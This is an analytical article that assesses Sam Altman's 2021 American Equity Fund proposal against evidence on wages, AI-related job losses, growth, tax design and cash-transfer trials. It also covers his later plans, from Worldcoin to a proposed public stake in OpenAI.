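Corporate profits before tax also rose, from a little under $3 trillion a year in early 2021 to about $4 trillion by the end of 2024, somewhat faster than the economy grew. Owners have also gained from higher share prices. In the first three months of 2023, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia rose 90% and shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, rose 76%, partly because of hopes for AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The labor share doesn't reflect gains like these, because a rise in an asset's price isn't income from production.

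The labor share has fallen, as Altman predicted, but it was already falling before his essay. It had been above 60% for most of the second half of the 20th century and dropped sharply after 2000, long before chatbots were widely used. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few dominant companies. By 2025 Altman sounded less certain, writing that the balance between capital and labor "could easily get messed up."

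Altman expected sufficiently powerful AI to push the price of labor toward zero, but the price of labor has not fallen in general. Average hourly pay rose about 23% between March 2021 and November 2025, while consumer prices rose about 22%. The true gain in pay was probably a little larger, because many low-paid workers were out of work in early 2021, which made the starting average too high.

### Is AI reducing employment?

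If AI is moving income away from workers, the effect should appear first in the jobs AI does best. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found some evidence of this among young people, but no general loss of jobs. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A year earlier, the researchers had put the relative decline at 13%, using records from the payroll company ADP.

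A report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs, and the report names AI only as a possible cause.

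AI is unlikely to explain all of it, given the timing. In April 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and could not do most office jobs. The Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates quickly for a year, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. A company in that position would cut back on junior office staff even without AI.

Studies from other countries have similar findings. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employment. In Canada, hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, and Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in November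 2026. Anyone who examined only the exposed jobs could mistake a general slump in youth hiring for an effect of AI.

By a rough calculation, AI's effect on white-collar jobs could explain about a third of the fall in the labor share, even on generous assumptions. If AI caused all 1.5 million of the missing jobs, each would have paid $100,000 including benefits, and businesses produced just as much without them, workers would have lost $150 billion a year. That is about 0.6% of what businesses outside farming produce, while the labor share was about 1.8 percentage points below its average for the decade. It is more plausible that AI has made it harder for some young people to start a career and has so far had a small effect on how the country divides its income.

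### Growth

Altman predicted that growth would become extremely rapid once AI began to arrive. That condition is more clearly met than the one he attached to wages. AI has begun to arrive, but growth has stayed ordinary. Inflation-adjusted US GDP was about 14% higher in the third quarter of 2025 than in the first quarter of 2021. Some of that was recovery from the pandemic, and from the end of 2021 the economy grew by about 2.4% a year, similar to its rate in the 2010s. In the second quarter of 2026 the annual rate was 1.5%, according to the investment research firm Zacks.

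Without adjusting for inflation, GDP had risen by about 37% by the third quarter of 2025. The American Equity Fund's full tax would begin once GDP had grown by 50%. Altman says the previous 50% rise took 13 years, which is true only if growth includes inflation, since real GDP took about 20 years. If Congress had passed the law in March 2021, inflation of nearly 4% a year and modest real growth would have put GDP about 45% above its starting point by late 2026. The full tax would probably begin in 2027, well ahead of Altman's ten years, mainly because of inflation.

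AI investment has visibly affected the growth figures, though economists disagree about how to count it. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that without investment in data centers and information technology, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). He didn't think the economy would actually have stalled without AI, because lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries and might have made up about half of the difference.

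Imports reduce the figure further. When an American company spends $1 million on chips from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 million, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports because GDP covers only domestic production, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that the AI boom gave demand an outsized boost in the first three quarters of 2025 but contributed less to growth once they accounted for imports.

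Furman more recently estimated, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), that building data centers has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Including extra spending by people whose shares rose in value brings the total to about 0.6%. Both effects come from spending based on the expectation that AI will be valuable. Altman had in mind growth from AI doing useful work, and Furman calls the evidence for such productivity gains "debatable and not large."

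The productivity figures support Furman's caution. Output per hour of work grew by roughly 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, which looks like the start of a boom. But economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimate how much the economy produces from a given amount of labor and equipment, after allowing for how hard businesses are using them. That measure grew by just 0.07%, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The estimate is volatile and often revised, so one weak year doesn't prove that AI has had no effect, but growth of 0.07% is far from extremely rapid.

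GDP may also miss some of AI's benefits. If a client who would have paid a lawyer $1,000 gets equally good advice from a chatbot for a few cents, the client is better off, but GDP falls by almost $1,000 unless the client spends the savings on something else. Falling prices could also delay the Fund's full payments, because its threshold appears to be set in dollars not adjusted for inflation, and rapid price drops would hold down the GDP figure.

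## The Fund's critics, the cash experiment and Altman's later plans

Altman foresaw several ways companies and voters could undermine the American Equity Fund, and he had an answer to most of them. He said less about the Constitution, and he probably underestimated the damage to asset prices.

### Weaknesses that Altman named

Taxing every large company that earns enough of its revenue in America would remove most of a company's reason to move abroad, but the tax could also apply to companies that have always been foreign. Toyota might owe 2.5% of its worldwide value every year because it sells so many cars in the United States. Congress could instead tax each company's value in proportion to the share of its sales made in America, but the Fund would then collect much less from companies like Apple, which makes most of its sales abroad.

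Four months after the essay, the Berkeley economists Saez and Zucman (2021) made a similar proposal in *A Wealth Tax on Corporations' Stock*, but dealt with relocation differently. Their tax would cover all listed companies and large private ones with headquarters in any G20 country, which would leave few attractive places to move to. Companies could pay in new shares, as in Altman's plan, but the rate would be 0.2% a year, less than a tenth of his.

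The tax would also apply to large private companies, which would now include Altman's own, OpenAI. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). At the full rate, it would owe about $21 billion in shares a year. Private companies would be harder to tax because they have no daily share price, only the price in occasional deals with investors, and they have some control over when those deals happen.

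The tax would encourage companies to pay money out to shareholders instead of investing it, and Altman had no solution to this. He wrote only that the tax must be much smaller than companies' average growth rate. Money that stays in a company adds to its market value, and the Fund would take 2.5% of that value every year. Shareholders who receive the money can buy bonds or foreign shares, which the Fund might not tax. A new factory would have to earn about 2.5 percentage points a year more than those alternatives to be worth building. Some of the money would go to start-ups too small to owe the tax, so the economy wouldn't lose all of the investment, but the loss would still be a serious problem for a plan that relies on growth.

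He suggested that either federal assessors or the local officials who already value property could value the land. If too many sale prices in an area were far above or below the official values, the government would reassess every other property there. This would catch officials who undervalue homes to please local voters, but not mistakes in dividing a property's value between the land and the building, because most sales include both.

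Altman wanted a constitutional amendment to stop voters from raising their own dividend. It would be a strong safeguard, but it would need approval from two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

### The Constitution, asset prices and control of the shares

The Fund may need an amendment anyway. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and a tax on land is the standard example. If two states have equal populations but land in one is worth twice as much, owners in the poorer state would have to pay double the rate. The Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes from this rule, but not taxes on property.

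The company tax has a better chance in court. Congress could defend it as a charge for doing business as a corporation, an argument the Supreme Court accepted for a tax on corporate income in 1911. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court avoided ruling on wealth taxes, though opinions from four of the nine justices suggested it would be hard to persuade them that such taxes are constitutional. A single constitutional amendment could authorize both of Altman's taxes and cap their rates.

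Altman's assumption that the tax would lower asset prices by 15% looks too optimistic. If a plot earns its owner $4,000 a year and sells for $100,000, it returns 4%. Buyers who still want 4% after a 2.5% tax need the plot to earn 6.5% of its price, so they will pay only about $61,500, or 38% less. By the same reasoning, prices would fall by 15% only for assets that yield about 14% a year, and few assets yield that much.

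The true fall would probably be smaller than 38%, because a tax on most American assets would leave investors with fewer alternatives, so they might accept lower returns. Altman also thinks cheaper land is good for society, since more people could afford it. But whoever owned the land when the law passed would bear the loss, including families with large mortgages. Phasing the tax in would help them less than he hoped, because buyers would immediately take the future tax into account.

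Other critics worry about who controls the shares. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government can't regulate AI companies neutrally if it owns part of them, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. The Fund would largely avoid this problem by passing the shares on to individuals, but these millions of new shareholders might oppose any regulation that lowered share prices. Altman answered that the country would still need strong leadership from its government.

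An essay on TaxProf Blog makes a broader objection, that taxing ownership weakens centers of initiative outside the state and increases political control. The essay objects less to land taxes, because land is visible, fairly simple to value and not a source of innovation. The land tax is therefore the half of Altman's plan with the better economic case, although it also has the bigger constitutional problem.

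### What the Fund would pay now

American listed companies were worth roughly $70 trillion at the end of 2025, up from the $50 trillion in Altman's estimate. No agency publishes a yearly value for all private land, but house prices rose by about a third over the same period. If land values rose as much, the $30 trillion he estimated would now be about $40 trillion. The table applies his method to these values, assuming no further growth.

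| Step | Companies | Land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the end of 2025 | $70 trillion | $40 trillion | $110 trillion |
| After a 15% fall | $59.5 trillion | $34 trillion | $93.5 trillion |
| Tax at 2.5% | $1.49 trillion | $0.85 trillion | $2.34 trillion |
| Per adult (250 million) | $5,950 | $3,400 | $9,350 |

The total is nearly nine-tenths of what the federal individual income tax raised in fiscal 2025. If asset prices fell by 40% instead of 15%, the payment would be $6,600.

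Company values have grown about 7% a year, just fast enough to double in a decade, and land values have grown a little more slowly. If both keep up that pace, the payment in 2031 would be about $13,100, close to Altman's $13,500. He was wrong about what the money would buy, because after inflation through October 2026, $13,100 is worth only about $10,300 in 2021 dollars.

### The cash experiment

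Altman also helped pay for a study of what people do with regular cash, reportedly giving about $14 million of the $60 million raised for it. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that grew out of Y Combinator, ran the study in Texas and Illinois. It randomly assigned 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023, and a control group of 2,000 to receive $50 a month. All were between 21 and 40 when they joined, and their household incomes averaged about $29,900.

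*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) found that recipients' income from other sources fell by about $1,800 a year relative to the control group. Their participation in the labor market fell by 4.1 percentage points, and they worked one to two hours less a week. Their partners cut back by about as much, so the household's other income fell by about 28 cents for every dollar it received.

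Most of the extra time went to leisure. Recipients didn't find better jobs, and the researchers could rule out even small improvements in job quality. Recipients were more interested in starting a business but no more likely to do it. Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues (2026) did find in *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* that other household members were more likely to enter education or training.

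Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, found that household spending rose by at least $300 a month, mainly on housing, food and cars. People tend to underreport what they spend, so the true increase was probably larger. Recipients' savings and other assets seem to have grown modestly, but so did their debts, leaving their net worth about the same.

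*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the cash led to large improvements in stress and access to food, but these soon faded. Recipients went to hospitals and dentists more often, but their physical health didn't improve, and neither did their mental health after the first year.

Employment results have been more encouraging in smaller trials. The American Enterprise Institute's review *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) covers 30 randomized trials with published results on employment. On average, the share of people with jobs rose by 0.8 percentage points, but in the four trials that paid at least 500 people, it fell by 3.2 points. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) concludes that cash strengthens employment, but it combines randomized trials with weaker designs and recipients' own accounts.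 The large trials deserve more weight because chance affects their results less.

OpenResearch paid people $12,000 a year, close to the Fund's promised $13,500. Its experiment is good evidence that a payment of this size wouldn't make most low-income people stop working. It is also evidence against some of Altman's hopes for the money, such as his hope that people would use it to start companies.

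The study can't settle how people would respond to the Fund itself, for several reasons:

- The payments ended after three years, and recipients knew they would. Someone with a lifelong dividend can more safely give up a job.
- Only one person in each household received the money. Under the Fund, a couple would get two dividends.
- All the money was cash, whereas more than 60% of the Fund's dividend would be shares. Some people might keep those, which could do more for their net worth.
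- Too few people took part to affect local wages or rents. Payments to every adult could raise both.
- Donors and a research grant paid for the study. The Fund's taxes would have their own effects on investment and land prices.

The results also come from an economy with plenty of jobs. If AI made work scarce, discouraging some people from looking for it would matter less.

### From tokens to computing power to shares

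Altman has backed several other plans since 2021, none of which includes a land tax. He was apparently still interested in the idea in 2023, when he quietly promoted Henry George's work during a world tour, according to Asterisk's *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism*.

The first was World, which Altman co-founded in 2019 and which launched as Worldcoin in July 2023. It scans people's irises to confirm that each is a real, unique person, then gives those who qualify a crypto token. Altman suggested that such a system could one day distribute income from AI. World could help prevent people from claiming a payment twice, but it doesn't generate money for the payments. The tokens are worth only what buyers will pay, and their price has fallen by more than 80% from its 2024 peak. Regulators in Kenya and Spain suspended the scans over privacy concerns.

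In May 2024 Altman proposed universal basic compute on the *All-In* podcast. Everyone would get a share of the computing capacity behind a future AI model, which they could use, sell or donate, for example to cancer research. In *Three Observations* (February 2025), he mentioned a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth, but thought that making AI as cheap as possible might work as well. He didn't say who would pay for either. A share of computing capacity would be valuable to a programmer, but a retired person who needs to pay rent would have to sell it, at a price that depends on demand from AI companies.

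By April 2026 the emphasis had returned to ownership. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. The company called the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and asked for feedback. That spring Altman said he no longer believed in universal basic income as he once had. The change was smaller than it sounds, since the 2021 plan already paid out more in shares than in cash.

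Senator Bernie Sanders wanted far more, and in June he announced a plan for the public to take half of the stock of the largest AI companies. According to Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting*, Altman asked for a meeting and told Sanders that he also wanted the public to own shares, but couldn't support 50%. Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June. His office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the bill's fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. A public commission would vote the shares and could block companies' decisions.

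On 2 July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. According to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026), other leading AI companies would do the same, and the resulting fund might pay yearly dividends, as Alaska's oil fund does. Tom's Hardware reported that none of Google, Meta and Anthropic had indicated that they would take part. The talks were at an early stage, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. No agreement has become public since.

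| Plan | Who pays | Compulsory? | What people receive | Land included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Equity Fund (2021) | Large companies' shareholders and landowners | Yes, every year | Shares and cash each year | Yes |
| World (2023) | Investors and token buyers | No | Crypto tokens | No |
| Universal basic compute (2024) | Not specified | Not specified | A share of computing capacity | No |
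| Compute budget (2025) | Not specified | Not specified | Use of AI | No |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund (April 2026) | Not settled | Not settled | A stake in growth from AI | No |
| Sanders's bill (June 2026) | Large AI companies' shareholders | Yes, once | Yearly payments and public control of votes | No |
| The 5% offer (July 2026) | Shareholders of OpenAI and perhaps its rivals | Not for OpenAI | Possibly dividends or shares | No |

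At a valuation of $852 billion, 5% of OpenAI is worth $42.6 billion, enough for a one-time payment of about $170 to each of 250 million adults. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value a year, each adult would get about $8.50 a year. Stakes in Google and Meta would add much more, but the total would still be far below the Fund's $9,350 a year.

Altman's defenders could see the offer as a return to the essay's central idea, that people should own part of the companies that benefit from AI. It could also be a way to replace a permanent tax with a voluntary gift. The size of the offer supports the second interpretation, because the 2021 tax would have taken nearly as much of OpenAI in two years and about 22% in ten. Congress could still bring the offer closer to the 2021 proposal by requiring every leading AI company to contribute every year.

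OpenAI also stood to gain from the offer. The White House had recently asked it to restrict the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial interest in such decisions. The essay *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* calls the incentives perverse and argues that 5% isn't nearly enough to cover the damage if AI is as disruptive as its makers expect.

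### Has the idea been popular?

Altman predicted that the Fund would be "enormously popular" and that politicians who embraced it early would be too. The first prediction is untested because nobody has tried the Fund, and the second has little support so far. Andrew Yang, the American politician best known for promising people regular cash, came fourth in the Democratic primary for mayor of New York three months after the essay.

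In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 54% of Americans opposed a federal payment of $1,000 a month to every adult and 45% supported it. Alaska's experience is more encouraging for Altman's proposal. Residents have received a yearly dividend from the state's oil fund since 1982, and politicians have found it risky to cut. But the dividend never required a new tax on people's homes, and about two-thirds of American households own their homes.

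Altman was more accurate when he wrote that a movement both pro-business and pro-people would unite "a remarkably broad constituency." By June 2026 President Trump and Sanders both favored a public stake in AI companies. They were not close to agreeing on its size or who should control it, and neither had proposed taxing land.

### From "unstoppable" to limits

In the 2021 essay, Altman twice called the changes from AI "unstoppable" and treated AI's help in building better AI only as a reason to expect faster progress. He now wants to restrain that process. On 30 November 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal didn't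 say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

Altman went further in a podcast released on 6 December. Newsweek's Tom Sanders reported that Altman wasn't very confident AI could be left to improve itself without anything going wrong for people, so there would have to be limits on "how fast and how far" it goes. In 2021 he had treated the pace of AI as fixed and asked governments to adapt to it. If governments can slow it down, they have more time to decide how to share the gains.

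In the same podcast, Altman said GDP might fall as AI makes things cheaper, even while people's lives improve. In that case, the economy might never reach the 50% growth that would trigger the Fund's full tax.
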